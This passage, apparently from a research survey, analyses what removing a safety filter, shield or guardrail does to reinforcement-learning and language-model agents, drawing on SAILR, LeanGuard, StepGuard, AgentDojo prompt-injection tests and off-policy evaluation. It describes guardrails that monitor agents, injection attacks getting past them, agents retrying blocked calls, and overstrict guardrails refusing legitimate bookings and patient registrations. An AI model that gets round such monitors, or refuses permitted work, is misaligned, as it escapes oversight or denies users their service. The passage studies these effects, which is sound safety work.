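The guarantee assumes that unsafe states are permanent and earn no reward, and that the backup policy is safe from the starting states. It still holds if the risk estimates are too low by up to σ, but the bound is then weaker. The full bound adds (σ + η)/(1 − γ) to the risk, where η is the intervention threshold. In some experiments, Wagener and colleagues used thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 with γ = 0.99. The added term is then at least 8 and 20, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A sharper inequality in the proof limits the filtered agent's risk only to 0.89 and 0.95 at best, so reassurance about those set-ups has to come from the experiments.

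The filter must also leave at least one allowed action in every state where it blocks something. Wagener and colleagues give an example that violates this condition. A step earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the filter blocks every action. With γ = 0.99, the penalty of −1 at the next step is discounted to −0.99, so the total is 0.01, more than the 0 from a safe alternative. The best policy for the surrogate problem therefore accepts the penalty, and without the filter it always ends in the unsafe state. A larger penalty would fix this example, but the problem would return if enough steps came before the penalty, because each step discounts it further.

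The agent may also earn less reward, because it never explores what the filter cuts off. Let P be the (discounted) probability that the best policy would trigger the filter at some point. The final policy's total reward is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε_L below the best policy's. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.1, the first term is 20 out of a possible total reward of 100. This term is zero if the best policy never triggers the filter.

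Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, a point robot (ten random seeds) and a running robot called the half-cheetah (eight seeds). The point robot earned reward for circling fast at a radius of 5 but had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line, and its backup policy was to brake. Compared with three constrained-training methods, SAILR earned more reward, was safer after training and had fewer violations during training. The half-cheetah had to keep one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 units above the ground. On this task, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods, and after training it performed about as well as Achiam and colleagues' algorithm.

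An agent that commits no violations while training with a filter can still be unsafe without it. One half-cheetah filter predicted the robot's height one step ahead and intervened if it would fall outside 0.4 to 0.9. There were no violations during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the filter. Wagener and colleagues think this filter probably left the robot in states with no allowed action. Training with a filter that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe without it.

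The size of the penalty also mattered. The bound divides the learning error, ε_L, by the penalty, so the half-cheetah's usual penalty of 0.1 multiplies that error by ten. Larger penalties made the half-cheetah safer when it ran without the filter but lowered its reward. With the 16-step filter, any penalty above zero was enough, while the one-step filter needed a fairly large one. This may help explain why Hamilton and colleagues' small penalty for interventions worked in some docking tasks and not in others.

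Removing the filter from a SAILR agent tests whether training succeeded, so little change is the expected result. That result doesn't show that the filter was unnecessary, because the filter shaped the policy. It also gives little evidence about what would happen if a gust of wind or a software fault put the robot beyond the filter's boundary, where it has still never been.

### Fading the shield out

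Another approach gives the agent some experience of the danger before removing the shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point. The shield allows only actions that leave the agent able to avoid every bad state and reach the goal. Computing it requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

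In two of the conditions, the agent trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes. The shield was then either switched off at once or applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The figures below are averages over the six tasks for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, with 5,000 episodes of training and at most one violation per episode.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
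|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, but after it was suddenly switched off, the agent committed a violation in about 47 per cent of the remaining 4,000. The agent had learned something useful, since it ended up with about half as many violations as an agent that never had a shield. But fading the shield out led to about a hundredth as many violations after training as switching it off suddenly.

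When the shield applies with probability 0.9, one in ten of the actions it would block goes through, and the agent experiences the consequences. Fading therefore addresses both gaps gradually. Why the other agent didn't catch up is less obvious, since it had thousands of episodes to learn from its violations. Perhaps the sudden run of large penalties pushed it into a poor policy it couldn't recover from. Rewards in these tasks are rare, and Carr and colleagues report that unshielded agents often settle into such policies. In one task, the unshielded agents learned to stay in a safe corner and never approach the goal.

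The agents continued to learn, so these experiments don't test what happens when a filter is switched off while the weights stay fixed. A test immediately after episode 1,000 would show what the shielded agent does alone, while one after episode 5,000 would mostly show what it has learned since. The low count during fading also includes episodes in which the shield was still partly on. The method needs some real violations, so it suits simulators and shields that are stricter than necessary. Carr and colleagues recommend it for cases where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

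### Training without the mask from the start

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that if shielded training leaves gaps, training without any constraint lets the agent learn from its mistakes but can damage the policy in a different way. The paper's masks block actions that are unsafe or can't work in the current state, such as descending stairs where there are none.

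An unmasked agent in a corridor tries to descend, gains nothing, and learns to do so less often. Its network uses the same parameters in every state, so the update also makes descending less likely at a staircase it hasn't reached yet. By the time it gets there, it may almost never try the one action it needs. For a policy whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features and that starts with n equally likely actions, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that after T updates

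probability of the action at the unvisited state ≤ e^(−K) / n

K is the sum of the suppression from each update. An update adds more to K when the learning rate is higher, when it suppresses the invalid action more strongly in the visited states, and when those states' features overlap more with the unvisited state's. The result requires the overlap to be positive and the invalid action to be worse than some valid alternative in every state the agent has visited. A bonus for trying varied actions can stop the decline at some level above zero, but can't prevent it.

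In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, unmasked agents began with a probability of about 0.023 of descending at a staircase. This fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. Masked agents kept the probability between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents eventually recovered, and the best type reached an average return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the same type with a mask.

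Without the true mask, the masked agent's return fell to −0.9. This drop is far worse than the one Huang and Ontañón found in their strategy game, but the comparison may be unfair. The results table lists the figure under "predicted" masks, and this agent had never trained a predictor. If an untrained predictor supplied the masks, they may also have blocked some valid actions, and removing the mask entirely could have done less harm.

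Zabounidis and colleagues address this by training the network to predict the mask from what the agent observes, alongside its main task. The version that gives more weight to prediction errors that would change the agent's behaviour scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its own predictions. Because a learned copy replaces the mask, a test without the true mask measures how accurate the copy is in the states its own errors lead to.

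The suppression result also complicates the comparison with an agent retrained without the constraint. That agent might avoid a blocked action because it has learned about the danger, or because training has suppressed the action everywhere, including where it would be safe and useful. This suppression could also improve safety by discouraging a dangerous action in dangerous states the agent hasn't visited, a protection that a masked agent lacks.

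### The case for keeping the filter on

Preparing an agent to run without the filter is unnecessary if the filter can stay. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce long-run performance. If the filter allows everything that the best safe policy would do, the agent can still follow that policy with the filter in place. It misses only rewards that require unsafe behaviour. SAILR's performance loss disappears under nearly the same condition.

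*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano et al., 2025) studies agents that train with the filter they will use later. On this view, relying on a filter is no more a fault in an agent than relying on the brakes is in a driver. This seems right to us when the filter is reliable, permissive and needs little compute. Keeping the filter also avoids having to prove anything about states that nobody wants the robot to reach.

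Some filters don't meet those conditions. Wagener and colleagues point out that some need heavy computation that is available only during training. Their half-cheetah runs with the 16-step planner took 24 hours each on 64-core servers. Exact information about which actions are valid may be available in a simulator but not on a physical robot. A shield may also be too strict, and then the performance guarantee no longer applies.

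For an agent that will always have its filter, a removal test measures what happens if the filter fails. A collapse shows how much depends on the filter's reliability, but it isn't evidence of bad training. The result may also be close to arbitrary. If the filter turns every unsafe proposal into the same safe action and nobody penalises the proposals, policies that differ only in which unsafe actions they propose earn exactly the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favour one over another, so two agents with identical filtered records could behave very differently if the filter fails.

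## Does the same problem arise for language-model agents with guardrails?

The results for the delivery robot also apply to a language-model agent that can call tools, such as one that serves an online shop's customers, because it acts in steps. Its state is the conversation so far plus the condition of the files, accounts and tools it can affect. Its actions are messages and tool calls, such as issuing a refund. The filter is a guardrail that checks each tool call before it runs.

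Unlike the robot, these agents often have short episodes, with roughly four to nine tool calls per task in some of the tests below, which limits how much harm can grow with the square of the horizon. But one call can empty an account, so the harm from a single step varies far more than it does for a robot in a corridor. These agents also differ from the robot in that a refusal usually stays in the conversation for the rest of the run.

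### Which logs can replace a live run?

In the SafeMCP paper, Wang and colleagues compare their guardrail with seven others on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. They first ran the agent once through all the tasks with no guardrail. They ran it again only for SafeMCP, which removes risky tools from the agent's list, and for RL-Guard, which makes the agent propose a different action. For the other six, they checked which of the calls recorded in the first run each guardrail would have stopped.

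Their reason is that a guardrail that only stops the run can't lead the agent to new states. The guarded run is the same as the unguarded run up to the stop, so the unguarded log already contains all of it. Suppose we record 100 runs without a guardrail, and 40 of them end in harm. A guardrail flags 30 of those runs before the harm occurs, and also flags 10 harmless ones. We can work out, without running the agent again, that with the guardrail on, 10 runs would have ended in harm and 40 would have stopped early.

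The reasoning doesn't work in reverse. Suppose the guardrail has always been on, and the log shows that it stopped 40 of 100 runs. Each of those runs ends at the stop, so we can't tell from the log that 30 of them would have ended in harm and 10 wouldn't. If harm counts once per run, removing the guardrail could add anywhere from 0 to 40 harmful runs, which is the limit from the first-disagreement argument.

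Wang and colleagues' figures on computing overhead indicate how much a log recorded with a guardrail can leave out. On ToolEmu, the agent took 584 steps without a guardrail and 467 with AgentMonitor, which stops the run when it detects a risk. If both figures cover the same recorded runs, as the method suggests, a fifth of the unguarded agent's steps came after the point where AgentMonitor would have stopped it.

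If the guardrail lets the agent try again, the guarded and unguarded runs are comparable only up to the first refusal. After that, an evaluator needs the guarded log to see how the agent responds to a refusal and the unguarded log to see what the refused call would have led to.

Removing tools from the list can make the runs diverge even earlier. Masking an action in an ordinary policy network leaves the scores of the other actions unchanged. But a language model's input includes the list of tools, so a shorter list may change how it chooses among the remaining tools. The two runs could then diverge at a step where the unguarded agent would never have picked a removed tool.

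An experimenter could also take the log of a guarded run, restore the files and accounts to their condition at the moment of a refusal, and let the agent continue without the guardrail. This is the comparison from logged states that the performance difference lemma requires. When the agent is a language model, the conversation history can distort this comparison. The agent can infer from earlier refusals that a guardrail exists, and it may act as if the guardrail were still on. It might also respond differently to an inserted history than to one it produced itself. Both problems are smaller if the experimenter continues from the first refusal in a run and keeps the agent's own words up to that point.

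### Thirty-three calls or 1,702?

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tasks with and without a guardrail and reports enough detail for us to compare the counts. The agents handle requests from customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company in the τ²-bench benchmark, where another language model plays the customer. The guardrail checks each tool call against 45 rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. One rule is that the customer must confirm a change to an order before the agent makes it.

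Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions, for 1,390 runs per condition. The first condition had no guardrail. In the second, the guardrail returned a bare denial, stating only that the call had not run. In the third, the denial also included the broken rule and a hint about how to fix the call.

Sankar and colleagues replayed the unguarded runs through the rules and found that at least 33 forbidden calls, spread across 28 runs, had executed and changed something. The guardrail stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions. An operator with only the guarded logs might conclude that removing the guardrail would allow about 850 violations per 1,390 runs, 26 times the number the replay found.

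But the two counts measure different things. The paper's appendix lets us make them more alike:

| Calls | Both guarded conditions | No guardrail, by replay |
|---|---|---|
| All stopped calls, or calls that would fail a rule | 1,702 | at most 588 |
| Malformed, or for a tool the agent doesn't have | −551 | −312 |
| Software faults | −72 | not counted |
| Stopped only by rules stricter than the benchmark's policy | −164 | already left out |
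| Lacking only the customer's approval | −185 | replay can't check |
| Remaining calls | 730 | at most 276 |
| Remaining calls per condition | 365 | at most 276 |

Most calls in the largest group come from phone-company agents trying to use controls on the customer's phone that only the customer can operate. These calls fail even without the guardrail, so none of the 312 in the unguarded runs changed anything. The unguarded totals are upper bounds because a call that breaks rules in two categories counts twice.

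Retries account for some of the remaining difference. The 1,702 stopped calls were attempts at only 1,146 distinct actions. If the 730 remaining calls include retries in the same proportion, they represent about 245 distinct actions per condition, so the guarded and unguarded agents may have tried to break these rules about equally often. Even with similar totals, the guarded agents made 268 calls involving something that didn't belong to the customer, while only 13 calls of any kind in the replay lacked authority.

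Of the unguarded agents' 276 calls, 33, or 12 per cent, executed and changed something. The rest failed or only read data. If the same proportion applied to the guarded agents' 365 calls, removing the guardrail would allow about 44 violations per condition, much closer to 33 than to 850. But the 12 per cent comes from the unguarded runs and can't be calculated from a guarded log, because the guardrail stops each call before anyone can see whether it would have worked.

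The figure of 33 is probably too low because the replay can't show whether the customer had agreed to a change. In the guarded conditions, the guardrail denied 185 calls (about 90 per condition, including retries) only because they lacked the customer's approval. Most of them would probably have executed with the guardrail off. Some of these denials may have been mistakes, since another model simulated the screen on which the customer gives approval.

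Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each run broke the benchmark's written policy, including parts that the 45 rules don't cover. It flagged 9.7 per cent of the unguarded runs, 5.6 per cent of those with a bare denial and 6.5 per cent of those with feedback. The judge makes mistakes, and it was one of the five models under test. If its error rate is similar in all conditions, the difference of 3 to 4 percentage points, or about 45 to 57 runs out of 1,390, is probably a better estimate of the guardrail's effect on rule-breaking than either count.

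An independent measure is also useful because a guardrail always scores perfectly on the rules it enforces. With LeanGuard on, no executed call can break its rules. Sankar and colleagues tested two other guardrails against LeanGuard's rules and found violations in 28 runs with no guardrail, 22 with one and 36 with the other. Chance could explain both differences from the runs with no guardrail.

### How a refusal changes the rest of the run

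The two guarded conditions applied the same rules to the same models and differed only in what the agent was told after a denial. The guardrail stopped 983 calls (about 8 per cent of those it checked) when it gave a bare denial, and 719 (about 6 per cent) when it gave feedback. The disagreement rate in a guarded log therefore depends partly on what the agent is told after a denial.

After a bare denial, the agent's next attempt at the action repeated the same call in 30 per cent of cases, and the guardrail denied it again. With feedback, this happened in 22 per cent of cases. The second-smallest model made 1.9 blocked attempts per forbidden action with bare denials and 1.4 with feedback. Feedback also helped agents meet the missing requirement, for example by asking for confirmation, and then make the call successfully. They did this for 9.1 per cent of denied actions, compared with 5.5 per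 cent after a bare denial. In both conditions, most denied actions never went ahead.

The guardrail also affected how often the agents completed their tasks:

| Condition | All tasks | Shop | Airline | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 72.7% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 73.3% |
| Bare denial | 68.9% | 65.3% | 68.0% | 73.0% |
| Denial with feedback | 70.9% | 66.0% | 71.2% | 75.8% |

Overall, the 3.8-point loss with a bare denial is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the 1.8-point loss with feedback could easily be (p = 0.21). Nearly all of the loss comes from the shop tasks. One of the two stricter rules, which allows the agent to modify each shop order only once, may be partly responsible. An experiment that removed the guardrail could therefore find a clear change in task success or one that might be due to chance, depending on whether the guardrail had returned a bare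 denial or feedback.

Single runs can mislead here because the agent and the simulated customer both choose their words partly at random. The largest model scored 71.2 per cent with feedback and 75.9 per cent with bare denials, but this gap is weak evidence that the feedback confused it. The two conditions gave different results on 73 of its 278 tasks. In 51 of those, the guardrail never denied a call in either run, so the difference must have come from chance variation in the conversations. On the other 22, the model did better with bare denials on 13 and with feedback on 9, a difference well within chance.

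### Runs that match until the first stop

Sankar and colleagues reduced this randomness in a second benchmark, DTap, which tests agents against malicious instructions that an attacker gives directly or hides in content the agent reads. They started both runs of each task from the same saved state and had the agent always choose its most likely next word. The guarded and unguarded runs should therefore be identical until the guardrail first intervenes. In practice, 82.8 per cent of the pairs matched exactly up to that point.

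These pairs let us compare the first-disagreement limit with an actual effect. In six of the seven areas tested, 72.6 per cent of the matching attack runs contained a call that the guardrail would stop. If a successful attack counts once, removing the guardrail can't increase the success rate by more than about 73 percentage points. For direct and hidden attacks in those six areas, the pooled success rate was 34.5 per cent without the guardrail and 3.6 per cent with it, so the effect is about 31 points, less than half the limit. The comparison is approximate because the pooled rates also include pairs that didn't match and leave out runs that the benchmark failed to score.

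A first stop was even more common in ordinary tasks with no attack, at 76.2 per cent, so intervention rates alone would make these tasks look slightly more dangerous than the attacks. The guardrail in this experiment let the agent read data but not change it, so it blocked legitimate bookings and emails along with malicious ones. Ordinary tasks succeeded in 60.2 per cent of runs without the guardrail and 24.3 per cent with it.

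In every ordinary task in the seventh area, medicine, the guardrail refused early on to register the patient. Many later calls then failed because the patient wasn't on record, and the guardrail stopped those too. It stopped 36,511 calls in these tasks, more than twice as many as in ordinary tasks in the other six areas combined. The robot that stood at a door for 60 steps had the same problem. An unguarded agent would have registered the patient and never reached most of the states in which those stops occurred, so counting each stop as a prevented violation would greatly overstate how many violations the guardrail prevented.

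The matched starts made it much easier to tell the guardrail's effect from chance. Across all seven areas, agents completed 1,918 ordinary tasks without the guardrail but failed them with it, and the guardrail intervened in all but 13 of these.

This guardrail checks only tool calls, so removing it would not affect every kind of harm. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite the guardrail, none of the tool calls it allowed changed anything. The harm was in the agent's written reply, such as a false bill amount or a misleading diagnosis.

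### Do scores on fixed examples predict live results?

A guardrail's score on a fixed set of labelled actions has the same weakness as a same-state comparison, because someone else selected the states.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan found a large gap between such scores and live results for agents that operate a desktop computer. Their best guardrail, which uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9 per cent of the 324 fixed examples. In the live tests, the agent must carry out an ordinary request in an environment where a careless shortcut does damage. For example, the user asks it to delete their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that it should leave alone.

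Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and 2 runs stopped after repeated refusals. The guardrail changed only three outcomes. It made one unsafe run safe, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had been safe. Removing this guardrail would therefore make little difference on these tasks, despite its score on the fixed examples.

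The choice of examples explains part of the gap. The guardrail was right on every action from ordinary desktop tasks, but on only half of the 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, which are the most similar to the live test. Overall accuracy depends on the mix of states in the test set, just as a disagreement rate depends on whose states we average over.

Retries could also widen the gap. After a refusal, the agent gets feedback and up to two more attempts from the same state. The published scores imply that the guardrail caught about 70 per cent of the unsafe fixed examples. Suppose it caught live actions at the same rate, independently each time, and an agent proposed an unsafe action on every attempt. The guardrail would catch all three only 34 per cent of the time, so an unsafe action would get through in about two cases out of three. But the guardrail would tend to repeat its decision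 if the agent repeated its proposal, and feedback may lead the agent to propose something safer. We can't tell from a test on single actions how these effects balance out.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *StepGuard*. They scored several guardrails on fixed examples of individual steps, then used each one to guard the same agent in live tests. In the live tests, AgentDojo measures whether an attacker can take over the agent with instructions hidden in the content it reads, and AgentHarm measures whether the agent carries out harmful requests. The fixed examples cover similar risks. The guardrails include Qwen3-4B, a general language model, and TS-Guard, which comes from the *ToolSafe* paper.

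| Guardrail | Fixed examples, hidden instructions: accuracy | AgentDojo: successful attacks | Fixed examples, harmful requests: accuracy | AgentHarm: malicious score | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.1% | – | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 65.2% | 18.1% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 12.3% | 72.1% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
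| StepGuard | 95.7% | 1.2% | 73.8% | 3.4 | 52.8% |

For hidden instructions, the four guardrails ranked in the same order on the fixed examples as in the live tests. This agreement is encouraging, but four guardrails are too few to establish a general rule. For harmful requests, the guardrail with the lowest accuracy allowed the least malicious behaviour, because it blocked so much that the agent completed only 18.7 per cent of the harmless tasks. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between blocking too much and blocking too little, which have opposite effects on the states a live agent reaches.

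ShieldAgent-THU's live results are hard to predict from its error rates on fixed examples. On those examples, it caught 96 per cent of unsafe actions and wrongly flagged 58 per cent of safe ones. In live runs on AgentDojo, attacks still succeeded in 18.1 per cent of cases, and the agent completed 85.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7 per cent without a guardrail. The earlier error rates should have stopped almost every attack and made most ordinary tasks fail, so the guardrail must have flagged far fewer actions in the live runs.

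StepGuard's false alarms were also much less of a problem in live use than its test scores suggest. It correctly passed 78.4 per cent of safe actions in one fixed test, and it checked an average of 4.22 calls per task on AgentDojo. At those rates, only about 36 per cent of tasks would avoid a false alarm, yet the agent completed 90.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. The actions in the fixed test were probably harder to judge than those in a typical AgentDojo task, though the agent may also have recovered from some false alarms.

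Small differences on fixed examples can also become larger in live runs. Zheng and colleagues compared two versions of StepGuard with overall accuracies of 81.5 and 82.2 per cent. With the second version, the agent completed ordinary tasks at a rate 5.4 percentage points higher on AgentDojo and 6.7 points higher on the similar AgentDyn test. The rate of successful attacks was only 0.3 points higher on each.

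### What a test without the guardrail measures

Zheng and colleagues also ran the agent without a guardrail, so we can calculate the effect of removing StepGuard in each live test. Removing it raises the attack success rate by 23.9 points on AgentDojo and 11.9 on AgentDyn, and the malicious score on AgentHarm by 19.4 points. We couldn't have predicted these differences from the unguarded results alone, which were similar, with attack success rates of 25.1 per cent on AgentDojo and 21.2 per cent on AgentDyn, and a malicious score of 22.8 on AgentHarm.

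The same problem arises when evaluators switch off a developer's safety classifiers, the models that screen requests and responses, to find out what the underlying model can or will do. If the model then does something harmful in 25 per cent of runs, that is the rate without classifiers. The classifiers' effect is the difference between this rate and the rate in a matched test with them switched on. Without the matched test, evaluators know only that the classifiers prevent harmful behaviour in at most 25 per cent of runs on those tasks. The classifiers could prevent almost none of it, or even increase it if their refusals push the model towards more harmful behaviour.

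## What can logs show without running the unconstrained agent?

Sometimes running the agent without its constraint is unsafe, and the constrained agent's logs are the only data available. We can use these logs to set limits on how large the effect of removing the constraint can be, and we can narrow those limits with information about what happens after a blocked action.

### Counting the episodes with an intervention

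By the first-disagreement argument, if removing a filter changes nothing else, an episode in which the filter never intervened would have gone the same way without it. The share of episodes that removal changes is therefore at most the share with at least one intervention.

Suppose a log covers 1,000 deliveries. The filter intervened in 200 of them, and 10 of the other 800 ended in harm. Those 800 would have ended the same way without the filter. We don't know how the 200 would have ended, so the harm rate without the filter would have been between 1 per cent (10 deliveries) and 21 per cent (210 deliveries).

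To work out the effect of removing the filter, we also need to know how many of the 200 deliveries with an intervention ended in harm with the filter on. If 20 did, the current harm rate is 3 per cent, and removing the filter could lower it by 2 percentage points or raise it by 18. These limits are 20 points apart because 20 per cent of deliveries had an intervention.

The limit counts episodes instead of interventions, so it doesn't increase each time an agent retries a blocked action, as the robot stopped at the door does.

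When harm adds up step by step, the time of the first intervention also matters. If the filter first intervenes at step 91 of a 100-step delivery, removing it can affect only the last ten steps. If the filter intervenes in 200 of 1,000 deliveries, always starting at step 91, and harm is at most 1 per step, removing it changes average harm by at most 2 per delivery. If those interventions started at step 1, the limit would be 20.

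If a filter never intervened in 1,000 deliveries, it would probably intervene in fewer than 0.3 per cent of future deliveries, provided they are similar. For a mask, the log has to include the probability the agent would have given to the masked actions. If that probability is 0.002 at each of 100 steps, about 18 per cent of episodes without the mask would include an action it blocks.

These limits fail if the agent can tell that the filter is gone, because any episode could then change, including those without interventions. They also fail if the filter has effects that the log doesn't count, such as delaying every action or shortening the agent's list of tools. Finally, they can fail if one episode affects the next. If a robot breaks a door on Monday, the door may still be broken when it starts Tuesday's deliveries, and an agent that keeps learning will have changed by then.

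### Why reweighting can't recover a blocked action

Estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. The standard method is importance weighting, which gives each logged episode a weight equal to how much more likely it would have been under the other policy. The environment responds to actions in the same way for both policies, so its probabilities cancel out. As Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, the weight is then a product with one factor per step:

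weight = product over all steps of (other policy's probability of the action ÷ logged policy's probability of the action)

If the logged agent turned left with probability 0.5 and the other agent would have done so with probability 0.25, that step halves the weight. Averaging weight times cost over the log gives an estimate of the other agent's total cost.

Reweighting logged episodes works only if the logged agent had some chance of taking every action that the unconstrained agent might take. A hard constraint gives blocked actions a probability of zero, so the logs contain no episodes with those actions to reweight.

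The calculation can still produce a number, but that number can be wrong. In the shortcut example, the constrained robot always passes up the shortcut, and the unconstrained robot passes it up with probability 0.99 at each step. Every logged episode therefore has a weight of 0.99^100, or about 0.366, and a cost of 0. The estimated cost is 0, although the true cost is 36.6 if the region has no exit.

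The one warning sign is that the weights average 0.366, when they should average 1. The missing 0.634 is the probability that the unconstrained robot takes the shortcut at some point. Analysts often divide the result by the sum of the weights, which usually makes estimates more accurate but would hide this warning sign.

A partial remedy is to let the filter occasionally pass an action it would normally block. If it passes each such action with probability 0.1, each pass multiplies the episode's weight by 10, so an episode with three passes gets a weight of 1,000.

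Suppose also that every episode without the filter would include three of these actions and end in harm. The filter would let all three through in only one logged episode in 1,000. Every other episode would get a weight of 0, because it contains a replacement action that the unconstrained agent would never have taken. A log of 1,000 episodes then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no episode with all three actions, which gives an estimated harm rate of zero. It has about the same chance of containing exactly one, which gives the correct rate of 100 per cent. If it contains two or more, the estimate is at least 200 per cent. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true rate would take about 100,000 episodes, and in about 100 of those the filter would let all three actions through and real harm would follow.

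### Weighting states instead of whole episodes

Weights can be huge even when both agents can take every action, because each weight is a product whose variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Liu, Tang and colleagues call this the curse of horizon and illustrate it with an agent that moves around a ring of positions. If the logged agent moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the other agent with probability 0.4, the variance of the episode weights after 100 steps is about five million, even though each agent spends equal time in every position in the long run.

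Their method avoids the long product by weighting each logged step separately. Each weight is the ratio of the two agents' probabilities of visiting the step's state, multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities of taking the logged action there. On the ring, the first ratio is always 1 and the second is either 0.67 or 1.5, however long the episode is.

The method can find the first ratio without running the other agent because an agent can only reach a state from the states before it. The correct weight for a state is therefore the average, over the logged steps that lead into it, of the previous state's weight times the ratio of the action probabilities. The algorithm searches for weights that satisfy this condition throughout the log.

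Liu, Tang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi, a pendulum and traffic lights. It was generally more accurate than weighting whole episodes, and for the taxi it was almost as accurate as running the target policy. But the logged and target policies were similar. For the taxi, the target policy came from 1,000 rounds of training, and the logged policy was a mixture of that policy and an earlier version from round 950.

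The method's theorems assume that the logged agent visits every state. A constrained robot that never enters the region beyond the shortcut violates this assumption, and the ratio there is infinite. Weighting states therefore helps with long episodes but not with states missing from the logs. Kallus and Uehara's follow-up, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), combines the visitation ratio with an estimate of future reward, but it still needs the ratio, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing states either.

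The method could work with a filter that sometimes lets the shortcut through. If the filter passes it with probability 0.1, about 4.8 per cent of the logged steps are in the region with no exit, compared with 36.6 per cent for the unconstrained robot. Each of those steps gets a weight of about 7.6, which is easy to handle. But collecting the log causes real harm, an average of 4.8 per delivery.

### Running the agent in a learned model

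Another approach is to learn from the log how the environment responds to actions, and then let the unconstrained agent act in this learned model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) do this for language-model agents in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. Their system, ADWM, alternates between the model and the agent:

1. The model translates its compressed record of the latest observation, such as a web page, into a form that the agent can read.
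2. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking a button.
3. The model generates a compressed version of the next observation by starting with random noise and refining it in stages.
4. The model predicts the reward and whether the episode is over. If it isn't, the process returns to step 1.

The model refines each observation towards versions that fit the agent's last action and lead to situations where the agent's later actions would be likely. The estimate is the average total reward over many of these simulated episodes.

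Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested ADWM on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping, all in text. For most comparisons, they took a published agent and made it act at random 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. They then used ADWM to rank these five versions without running them in the real environment. Its rank correlation with the true order ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 across six comparisons and averaged 0.82. Importance weighting averaged −0.61, because its weights ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

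This evidence is weaker than the average makes it look. The ranking covers only five versions, and in one household comparison the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. An evaluator could also have guessed much of the order without a model, because agents usually do worse the more often they act at random.

A removal test is also harder because it must estimate how much harm removal would cause, while these tests measured only whether ADWM ranked agents correctly. Liu, Xiong and colleagues provide no bound on the error over a whole simulated episode. Removing a filter can also push an agent's behaviour completely outside the logged data, a case they note their tests don't cover.

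ADWM's design may make this harder, because it keeps generated observations close to those in the log. Suppose we train it on logs from an agent whose guardrail blocked every unauthorised refund. The logs contain no examples of what follows such a refund, so the model might generate an ordinary confirmation page or another refusal. Either could look plausible, and we couldn't tell from the logs that it was wrong.

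### Recorded drives and live drives

Self-driving researchers have long tested whether offline tests predict live performance. In an open-loop test, they give a model data from a recorded drive and measure how far its steering or planned path differs from the expert driver's. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the open-loop test uses states the expert reached, while the closed-loop test uses states the model reached. An open-loop test is therefore a same-state comparison, with the expert as the constrained agent.

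Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models and compared their steering errors on recorded drives with how often they reached their destination in a simulated town. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two models had the same error of 0.0066 in a town they hadn't trained in, but one completed 1 of 25 trips there and the other completed 14.

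Two driving models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trials. A brief mistake at a bend can cause a crash but hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recorded drives included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when the test also used cameras facing 30 degrees to either side. Both changes add images of the road as it looks when the car is off course. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that test data should include recoveries from mistakes. Similarly, test data for a filter would include the states that blocked actions would lead to, but a constrained agent's log usually lacks them.

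In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop tests can favour different systems. They used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores measure safety, progress and comfort over 15-second drives, in which other cars either follow their recorded paths or react. All scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

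| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, other cars follow recorded paths | Closed-loop, other cars react |
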